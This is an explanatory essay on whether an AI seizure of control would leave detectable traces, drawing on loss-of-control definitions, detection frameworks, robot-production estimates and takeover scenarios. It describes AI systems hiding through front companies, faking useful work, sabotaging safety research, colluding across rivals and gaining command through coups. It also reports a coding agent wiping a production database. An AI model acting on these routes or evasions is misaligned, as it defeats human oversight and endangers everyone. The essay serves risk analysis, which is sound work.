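# Would an AI seizure of control from humanity leave visible traces?

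## What is the objection, and what would count as a trace?

An AI takeover, or seizure of control, is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain enough power over decisive institutions, infrastructure or armed force that humans can no longer overrule them. Some researchers rank it among the gravest risks of AI, while others think it unlikely. They disagree partly about how visible a takeover would be. Sceptics argue that AI systems could not take control without data centres, power plants, robots and money, or without open conflict, and that people would see these things in time. Those who worry reply that people might see them without suspecting a takeover.

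*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out tasks with many steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or handing work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Most agents depend on data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling equipment. Inference means running a finished AI model, as opposed to training it, and an agent uses inference every time it reasons or acts. Capital expenditure is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

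### Loss of control

A seizure of control is one kind of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. The 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether cases where recovery is hard but achievable would count. The 2026 definition includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

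A seizure of control falls on the impossible side of that line and also involves power over something that matters. A self-copying program that nobody could afford to remove from the internet would be out of control, but if it ran nothing important, it would not have seized control.

Other definitions set a much lower bar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that, by this definition, loss of control has arguably happened already, as when a coding system wiped an entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. People using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether anyone has ever seen loss of control, and both be right.

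Stix and colleagues deal with this spread by sorting outcomes into three bands of severity. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control covers the most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction. To draw the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from governance documents, and kept the 12 whose damage they could estimate in dollars. They set the upper limit of Deviation at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none is a Deviation.

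Stix and colleagues used a single dollar estimate both for how severe an outcome is and for how hard it is to interrupt, and they left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. A permanent seizure of control that killed nobody and crashed no market would be as persistent as extinction but would cost very little, so it cannot be placed on their chart. That case is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes to detect a seizure by the damage it does.

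People can also give control away. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction from the 2025 edition of the international report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure, while in active loss of control, the systems circumvent or oppose oversight. The two can blend. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, found that as agents prove useful, their operators check the output less critically and gradually transfer authority they never meant to give. The objection about traces concerns active loss of control. Delegation happens openly, in contracts and press releases, and may alarm nobody for that reason.

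### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people should plan around the point of no return instead of the date of takeover. He defined the point of no return as the day when the people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before AI systems take over in the obvious sense, with firm political control, humans under their orders and a monopoly on violence. It might also come years before any dramatic acceleration in world economic output.

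He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman agent is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rivals are about to release their own versions. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power. In the last, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the danger seriously.

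None of these stories involves a secret factory. Where the agent is still in its box, there is no trace of a seizure to find because none has begun, yet it is already too late to act. A sceptic can fairly answer that these are failures of will in full public view, whereas the objection is about secrecy. That is correct, but the sceptic then concedes that people can see a danger clearly and still be unable to do anything about it. The objection is meant to show that we would be safe, and that requires being able to act on a danger as well as see it.

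The point of no return also depends on who is trying to act and by what means. A government that can order a utility to cut the power to a data centre reaches it later than a charity that can only publish warnings. Kokotajlo had people who work on AI risk in mind. For a question about humanity, the term more naturally means the moment after which no humans can prevent or reverse the loss of control, whether or not anyone knows it. He allowed that influence might decline gradually over several years. In that case "point" is a simplification, but a useful one because it sets a deadline for any warning.

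### Where the dispute comes from

The argument over whether anyone would notice goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary of one chapter, describes his scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. Second, the system becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities explode. Third, it prepares covertly by forming a robust long-term plan, pretending to be nice, and escaping human control if it needs to. Fourth, once it is strong enough not to need disguise, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

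Critics doubt that an AI could accomplish so much during the covert phase. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent machine's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. If Davis is right, intelligence alone would not be enough for a system to take control. It would also have to acquire things, which other people can see.

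The comments under Grace's summary contain both sides of the later debate. One reader imagined a share-trading AI that amassed trillions. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets for good rather than let one actor become so dominant. A third, discussing governments that might develop superintelligent AI in secret, wrote that states keep server farms anyway, so "what's one more?"

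More recent work considers a longer covert phase and looks for precedents. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a machine without a limited lifespan might prefer restraint and patience. Decades of preparation would leave more traces than a week would, but people would also have longer to get used to each one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean military's overthrow of President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, and suggests that an autonomous AI agent might one day coordinate something similar remotely, with few detectable signs beforehand. The comparison is instructive mainly because the plotters used an army that already existed in plain view and did not have to build one. The same passage adds that Allende could do little to prevent the military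 from defecting, so a better warning might not have helped him much.

### The objection as an argument

Stated in full, the objection has three premises:

1. AI systems cannot take control of the world without large resources or physical force.
2. Acquiring such resources at scale, or using such force, leaves marks that outsiders can detect.
3. Someone able to respond reads those marks before the point of no return.

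Therefore people would notice a seizure of control in time to stop it.

People who fear a takeover often grant something close to the first premise. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might detect and respond to AI threats, describes a hypothetical system that attempts a takeover only once it has amassed enough resources and influence to be confident of overpowering humanity. But influence can consist entirely of people's willingness to do what the system suggests. And the premise does not require that the resources be new, or that the AI system own them.

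The second premise gets most of its plausibility from the words "at scale", since anyone can hide a rack of servers but a power station is much harder to hide. The third premise is about how well people such as planning officers, bankers, journalists and intelligence analysts interpret what is in front of them. The argument depends most on this premise, but it is usually the one defended least.

A trace is any mark in the world that an outside observer could in principle detect, such as a building, a power load, a purchase, a payment or a casualty. Some defenders of the objection expect traces of buildout, meaning the construction or purchase of physical capacity such as chips, data centres, power supply, factories or robots. Others expect traces of harm, such as blackouts, sabotage, fighting or deaths. A new power plant may appear years before the danger, but it has many ordinary explanations.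 Mass death is harder to explain away, but it may come when it is too late to stop the takeover. The objection is most persuasive when its defenders combine the two and argue that an AI system must either build what it needs or take it from owners who will resist, and that both would be visible. Some add that weaker systems would try and fail in public first, which would teach people what to look for.

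Bollinger and colleagues, who set out to detect loss of control, list 12 observable traces to watch for, including transcripts of AI misbehaviour that users share, network traffic to companies that sell inference, and agents that do far more than a task requires. None of the 12 is a building or a power load. Procurement records and budget allocations come closest, and the researchers rate these as easy to collect but of only medium value for detection. When they published the list in June 2026, they had no confirmed case of loss of control to test it against, so it amounts to informed judgement. Still, it suggests that the researchers do not expect construction sites to reveal a loss of control.

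### Four steps from a trace to safety

A trace offers protection only if it leads to a response in time. People must first detect it, then recognise it as part of a seizure of control even when ordinary business would explain it just as well. They must also attribute it by establishing who or what was behind it, and in particular whether an AI system acted without human direction, a question that was theoretical until the AI incidents of 2026 made it practical. Finally, someone with the power to respond must act before the point of no return. The detection lag is the time between an action and the moment when such a person learns of it and its source. If the lag is longer than the time remaining before the point of no return, the earlier steps provide no protection. Later sections test these steps against the evidence.

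The step most often missing from the objection is recognition. Suppose a company called Northgate Storage buys a closed paper mill for its grid connection, fills it with servers and orders two gas turbines. The council approves the plans, a local newspaper prints a photograph, and an analyst who works with satellite images adds the site to a public list of data centres. Three parties have detected the trace. But Northgate is a front entity, one that acts in its own name on behalf of a hidden principal. The principal is an AI agent that instructs the directors by email, and the directors believe they work for an investor who wants privacy. Nothing in the plans, the photograph or the list distinguishes the mill from the other sites that companies converted that year, and nobody looks into it further.

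One remedy is to decide in advance what would count as alarming. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It separates indicators, the behaviours that would in theory signal loss of control, from indications, the documented cases of those behaviours. It then grades the situation from level 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. One of its seven indicators is the unauthorised acquisition of resources, which would be hard to apply to the paper mill because every purchase was authorised on paper. The levels also rise as incidents accumulate, so a system that behaved impeccably throughout its covert phase would add no incidents until the end.

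Suppose, using invented numbers, that a given trace has a 90 per cent chance of being detected, a 50 per cent chance of then being recognised, a 70 per cent chance of then being attributed correctly, and a 50 per cent chance of then prompting a timely and effective response. The chance that all four steps succeed is just under 16 per cent. A defender of the objection can reasonably reply that a seizure of control would leave many traces and that people need to interpret only one correctly. With ten independent traces at those odds, the chance that at least one leads to an effective response rises to about 82 per cent. But the judgements would not be independent, because an analyst who explains away one converted mill as part of the AI boom will explain away the other nine too. The more the ten judgements rest on that one assumption, the closer the chance falls to 16 per cent.

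## Why might taking control require data centres, robots and power plants of its own?

An AI system runs on hardware that people build, power and repair. If it killed those people, or if they all stopped working, the hardware would soon stop. This dependence is the best support for the objection's first premise, that AI systems cannot take control without large resources or physical force. Before a system could get rid of humans and keep running, it would have to replace their labour, which would take mines, factories, power stations and many robots.

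In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how far off that replacement is. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls the end point self-sufficient AI. She means AI systems so fully integrated with physical infrastructure that they could keep growing their own population without any human mental or physical labour, even if a plague killed everyone.

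### What keeps an AI system running

Every AI chip starts as quartz. Miners dig it up, refiners turn it into silicon, and a fabrication plant etches circuits into thin slices of the silicon. AI companies rely heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for this step. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers have tacit knowledge, meaning they know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

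A data centre needs constant electricity to run its chips and constant cooling to remove the heat they produce. Pumps fail, servers burn out and storms bring down power lines. In an earlier article for his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee pointed out that few if any robots could fix overhead lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Self-driving taxis have since made the driving example look weaker, though Lee expects even Waymo's working taxis to take years to spread. Making spare parts also takes people. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the jobs that the mine's machines cannot.

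Weapons take time for similar reasons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Critics of takeover scenarios argue that greater intelligence would speed up design much more than construction, testing and learning by doing. They also doubt that more thinking reliably speeds up science, since researchers publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago without any obvious acceleration in progress. But the number of papers is an imperfect measure of insight, which weakens that comparison. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, also shows that software can sometimes replace slow laboratory work.

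In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. Factory owners, for instance, needed decades to get much out of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. An AI system running its own factories would avoid some of these delays because it would have no staff to retrain or managers to persuade. It would still have to test its designs to find out which ones worked.

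Lee illustrates the objection with a thought experiment. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested that AI systems might develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. In a reply to readers on Understanding AI, an author who is evidently Lee imagines giving such a system a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would work out what they were making, and some would report it. On a deserted Pacific island, the system would have to build a port and an airport before it could start on the factory, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment.

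This is a very strong argument against the scenario in which an outsider builds a robot army from nothing. It is much weaker against scenarios in which an AI system works inside a defence contractor that already holds the permits, or uses what humans have built. The last route needs separate treatment.

### The RAND study

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to work out in detail what an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, also described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they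 did not count the collapse of society or the death of nearly everyone as extinction.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too dispersed. Extinction from a pandemic is harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

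In the last case, an AI heats the planet deliberately. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer and his colleagues estimated that a few hundred megatons of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. That is less than the mass of plastic that humans make in a year, so industry could make that much. But the AI would have to do so while international monitors were looking for such gases, and disguise both the purpose of the plants and the effects of the emissions. This case fits the objection best of the three, because nobody could hide an industry approaching the size of plastics manufacturing, although its owners might lie about what it was for.

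Vermeer and his colleagues concluded from the three cases that an AI would need four capabilities. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launch systems. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. And it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would have to continue the killing after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

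The RAND study is about extinction, but a seizure of control need not kill anyone. This is the Existential Risk Observatory's main criticism of the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Those who take power by force seldom kill all their future subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once an AI was in control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction later by any means and over any length of time.

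The Rotterdam example shows that an attacker can take control while killing few people, but not that it can do so with little force. The Dutch surrendered to an air force that could have bombed other cities and to an army already in the country. An AI that wanted a similar surrender would need comparable forces, whether it built them or took them over.

The criticism does, however, change which of RAND's four capabilities matter. A system that sought only control would not need the first, the objective of extinction. It would not need the fourth, the ability to run without human maintainers, at the start either, because the maintainers would still be alive and working. The fourth is the capability that requires the system to have its own robots, mines and power stations. The RAND study therefore gives good reason to expect a seizure of control to leave traces of force or persuasion, but much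 less reason to expect traces of a buildout.

### How long AI will need people

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a less than 10 per cent chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about robots. Makers already produce humanoid robots in the thousands, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main reason is poor control software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the hardware is also to blame. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. If Cotra is right, one software update could make every robot already in a warehouse much more capable overnight, with no new factory for outsiders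 to notice. On Lee's view, better hands would have to be manufactured first.

Lee also worries about repair, because a human body can work for decades but a robot is of little use if its elbow motor wears out in a week. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he cannot say exactly why. On the problem of tacit knowledge, Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on it because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by reading the textbooks and doing the jobs badly at first.

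Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI population would still need if it had millions of robots and could direct unskilled workers through earpieces. Cotra thinks the number might fall to thousands. Lee guesses tens of millions, because the awkward jobs are scattered across the world's mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces. But he accepts that an AI could make all the important decisions, with people wearing cameras and earpieces to carry them out, a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people would not put up with it.

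AI systems' dependence on human labour does not guarantee that people would resist. Workers can threaten to stop only if they know whom they are working for and can act together. Cotra guesses that AI systems need tens of millions of people today. She would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track that number, because once it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running.

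She also allows for a route that doesn't need robots. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that produced tiny self-replicating machines, part biological and part engineered, leaving far less to build. Nobody knows how hard such machines would be to develop. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

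### How fast a machine economy could grow

An AI's dependence on people protects humanity only until the AI can replace them. In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. AI first raises output by directing human workers, then robots take over the physical work and build more robots, and eventually much smaller machines replicate faster still.

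In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, quantifies the robot stage. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. He uses input-output tables, in which US government statisticians recorded what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of the same. In today's economy a new factory is of little use without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces what has worn out. If factories could also build robot workers, their owners could reinvest nearly all output in growth.

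On those assumptions, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every twenty months. Growth would be slower at the start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first, so people far from any robot factory would feel the boom.

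Binder has also estimated how fast power supply could grow if robot labour were abundant. Epoch AI reports that he designed a minimal solar power system that could double "on the scale of weeks". Growth is limited by the energy payback time, which *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, an essay in Binder's series, defines as the time a system needs to generate the energy that went into building it. In the essay's example, a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. If all of that energy went straight into new panels, growth could not exceed one-tenth per day, and the number of panels would take about seven days (ten times the natural logarithm of two) to double.

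The estimate of weeks assumes decades of engineering advances, so it does not describe anything that could happen soon. Such growth would also be hard to miss. At three weeks per doubling, one square kilometre of solar panels would grow to about a thousand in ten doublings, or seven months. Faster growth would therefore leave a larger trace but give people less time to respond.

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion to be possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the input-output tables describe how industries fit together and cannot show whether AI will manage every job or whether governments will allow such growth. Binder replies to the second point that some country would always be tempted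 to allow it. His figures also start from the whole industrial base of the United States, whereas a hidden AI project would start with almost none of it and would have to buy from outside whatever it could not yet make.

### From today's robots to a minimal workforce

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months. If that pace held, factories would make about 64,000 in 2026. They distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

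If production quadrupled every year up to 2025, makers had built roughly 20,000 humanoids in total by the end of that year. Suppose a minimal supply chain needs 20 million workers, the bottom of Cotra's "tens of millions", and, generously, that one robot can replace one worker. The number of robots would then have to grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings, which at six months each would end in late 2030. At that pace, the yearly rate of production during each doubling equals the number of robots at the end of it. The table compares that rate with Denain and Rivière's estimates of factory size and of how many humanoids the world's present supply of each part could support. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb.

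| Doubling | Humanoids in existence | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | Four factories like Agility's RoboFab in the US, all running at their full target |
| 2 | 80,000 | Eight such factories |
| 3 | 160,000 | Robot makers buying about a third of the world's planetary reducers |
| 4 | 320,000 | Robot makers buying nearly two-thirds of them, and other buyers running short |
| 5 | 640,000 | Demand for reducers above total world output, and new plants to make them |
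| 6 | 1.3 million | Shortages of torque sensors and precision encoders |
| 7 | 2.6 million | Shortages of precision screws, and five assembly plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas |
| 8 | 5 million | Shortages of motors and motion controllers, and ten such plants |
| 9 | 10 million | Twenty such plants, which take about 40,000 people to build |
| 10 | 20 million | Forty such plants |

The power supply would also be visible. If each robot drew 300 watts on average and relied on one data-centre chip drawing 700 watts (both rough assumptions), 20 million robots would need 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

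Five years is almost certainly too fast. Even if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The tenth doubling in the table requires 20 million. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If each doubling took nine months, the tenth would come in the middle of 2033. If each took a year, which is close to Binder's figure, it would come at the end of 2035. These estimates assume ordinary human management and leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up the later doublings.

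The number of doublings is not very sensitive to the guesses. If the supply chain needed 2 million workers instead of 20 million, the count would fall from ten to a little under seven. If it needed 200 million, the count would rise to just over thirteen. The weakest assumption is that a humanoid robot can do a miner's or an electrician's job at all, and if it cannot, no number of doublings would be enough.

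From about the third doubling onwards, suppliers, competitors and journalists would be following this growth closely. But they would see it as an industry, with companies announcing sales targets and governments competing for the plants, so it would still be difficult to recognise as a step towards taking control. At the tenth doubling, AI systems could manage without people. A system that could get people to obey its instructions would not have to wait until then, because people would still be running the mines and the grid.

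## Could AI take control using what humans have already built?

Humans are giving AI systems a growing part in running existing armies, banks, power stations and data centres. An AI system that could direct them would not need to build its own before taking control. This is the main reply to the objection's first premise, and writers on AI risk have developed it in four different ways.

### A headquarters that humans own

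In a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than skilled people, because there could be so many of them. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. With the same computing power, the developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

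Karnofsky accepts that, however many AI copies there were, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers if the copies' intentions became obvious. The AI systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build robots or weapons. They might use promises, deceit or blackmail to recruit human allies, who could rent servers and buy land in their own names. Or they might stay on their company's servers, exploit security holes there, and fake the outward signs of useful work. If they already operated military drones, they might defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government.

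Karnofsky thinks that limiting the number of AI systems would not remove the danger, because it would leave plenty of computing power for one escaped system to rent. Outsiders might see only people renting servers to run trading strategies. Northgate Storage, the invented company with the converted paper mill, would be a small headquarters of this kind. As a headquarters grew, people would notice AI systems seeking autonomy and gathering resources, but they might not grasp the scale of the threat until attacking the site had become too dangerous.

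It is hard to see how an AI secretly renting servers could come to control an armed territory. It could rent a server hall by signing a contract, but a weapons factory would need the permits, deliveries and workers that Lee described. Until the AI's headquarters had weapons, disguise would be its only protection, and a police raid could shut it down. Karnofsky answers that there could be many headquarters, some underground and some inside other people's hardware. But then many scattered systems would have to cooperate without any of them exposing the others. He assumed this cooperation for the sake of argument. When a reader questioned it, he replied that the probability seemed "at least reasonably high" if developers built all the systems by very similar processes. He also calls his account of how they would avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative".

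### Control by delegation

Karnofsky's AI systems have to hide, but *Takeover Not Required* describes a scenario with no hiding. It predicts that people will willingly give AI systems control of important infrastructure because they benefit from doing so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is trying to persuade the world to stop building ever more powerful AI, published it in March 2025 in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

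The process begins with ordinary improvements. In 2016 Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40 per cent. After a gain like that, the new level becomes normal, and going back looks wasteful. Competition adds pressure to rely on AI. In one hypothetical example, two investment firms have equally good trading systems. One employs a team to work out why the AI recommends each trade, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often.

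People also connect the best available system to the most things. So if a system ever became powerful enough to threaten everyone, it would probably already be running much of the economy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours similarly argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI systems in crucial economic roles would have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people.

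An outside observer could follow all of this in contracts, press releases and company accounts. The AI system would own nothing, and none of the purchases would look odd, because real hospitals and banks would be buying things they wanted.

The trading example is less convincing than it first appears, because a firm can cap the AI's losses without checking every trade. Stock exchanges already halt trading after steep falls without understanding any particular trade. Limits like these slow trading very little.

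A larger gap lies between running something and being able to keep control of it. A system that schedules a hospital's operations makes thousands of decisions, but the hospital can still cancel the contract. The system would have seized control only if it could prevent the cancellation or the hospital were unwilling to cancel. The MIRI writer's argument relies on the hospital being unwilling. If AI raises the number of lives a hospital saves each week from 100 to 200, removing the AI means letting 100 more people die every week, and few managers would propose that.

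Different hospitals might also use systems from different companies, so that no single system could take over. The writer concedes that this arrangement might last, but points out that each leading developer is trying to build one system that beats all the others.

### Through a state's own forces

Whoever commands a country's army, police and ministries can rule it without building anything. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group of people might use AI to gain that command. At present, a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need only the systems' obedience. A head of state could insist on military AI loyal to him personally, or someone at an AI developer could give a system a secret loyalty that testers failed to find.

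In that account, humans seize power. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the report explained how AI systems could end up with it instead. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily use other people to control it during the coup. A system with its own goals could then keep the power the plotters had told it to take. The commenter added that if AI systems took over a country and handed power to the person who gave the order, that would be reassuring, because it would suggest they do what people tell them.

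Before the coup, outsiders would see defence ministries buying AI for drones, logistics and command, though some of the spending would be classified. On the day, everyone would notice the arrests and the new leader on television. But people would blame the leader, and they might not learn for months whether he was still giving the orders or the AI was.

This route depends on armed forces first replacing most of the people who could refuse orders. Governments can avoid that by keeping human officers in the chain of command and buying separate systems from separate suppliers. A coup would also give AI control of only one country. Other governments would still have their own armies, and some have nuclear weapons, so AI would not have taken control from humanity unless the coup spread or the AI systems of rival states worked together.

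### Factories that governments want

Rival AI systems work together in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote after about 25 tabletop exercises. In the darker of its two endings, people lose control while the economy booms.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In September 2027 it finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. When OpenBrain adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research, as if they had been sabotaging it. A whistleblower leaks the findings to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

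Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4, and senior officials eventually consult Agent-5 for hours every day. The narrative describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

The factories are built afterwards. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell their own government the same about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones where AI systems plan production and officials waive regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers arrive for the high salaries. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries replace their AI systems with a joint successor as part of a peace agreement, without realising that it serves the old systems'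 goals. The successor expands the zones around the world and, in 2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

An observer in 2028 could visit the special economic zones, invest in them or apply for a job there. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US and China pursue full automation "over public objections", so the consent comes mainly from governments, investors and workers. Most people later accept the change as incomes rise and new medicines arrive.

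The scenario's factories go up implausibly fast. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that sceptics expect construction times and regulation to slow automation. A million robots a month by the end of 2028 is at least four times the rate that Denain and Rivière thought clearly achievable for humanoids two years later, though not all of the scenario's robots are humanoid, and their designers are far better engineers than any human. The timetable has also moved. In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues regarded 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028. A delay of a few years would not change the order of events.

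The politics matter more, because people in the story detect the danger and some of them correctly recognise it, but the fourth step, the response, fails. Two changed votes would have reversed the committee's decision, and humans keep control in the other ending, which branches off at that vote. Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue that the darker ending would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is hard to accept, because typical lobbyists often lose and their opponents hire lobbyists too.

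### The order of events

The objection assumes that an AI system must build first and take control afterwards. Only one of the four accounts follows that order.

| Order | What happens | Account | What outsiders could see before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildout before control | AI systems gather servers, money and weapons, then use them to take power | Karnofsky's headquarters | Sites with human owners and plausible businesses |
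| Control before buildout | AI systems gain command of existing institutions or forces, and build their own capacity later | *Takeover Not Required*, *AI-Enabled Coups* | Growing reliance on AI, and perhaps a coup with a human leader |
| Buildout by consent | Governments and investors pay for factories that AI systems run, and the AI systems eventually turn on people | *AI 2027* | Leaked warnings and officials who rely on AI advice, but no robot factories yet |

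To the people in the *AI 2027* scenario, events seem to follow the last row of the table, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the effective loss of control before the first special economic zone. The factories later turn the AI's influence over officials into physical power, so they come too late to serve as a warning.

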